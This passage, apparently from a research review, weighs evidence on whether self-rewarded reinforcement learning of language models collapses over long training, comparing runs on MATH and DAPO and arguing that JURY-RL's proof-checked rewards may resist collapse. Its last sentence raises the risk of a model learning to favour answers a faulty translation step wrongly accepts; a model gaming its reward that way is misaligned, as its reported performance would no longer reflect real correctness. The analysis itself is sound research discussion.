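None of these trials contradicts the claim by He and colleagues that tuning delays collapse but doesn't prevent it. Their most stable settings avoided collapse for about 1,000 steps, or roughly 512,000 samples, while Joarder's longest runs used at most 300,000 samples. MATH is also an easier test of stability, since Shafayat's voting runs collapsed only on the harder DAPO set. Challenging the claim would require stable training on DAPO for well over 1,000 steps, with several random seeds.

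JURY-RL should be the exception, because He's argument concerns rewards that come entirely from the model. When a proof succeeds, the reward no longer depends only on what the model already prefers. How well this protects a long training run depends on how often the proof fails and the fallback takes over, and on whether the model learns to favour answers that the translation step wrongly lets through.
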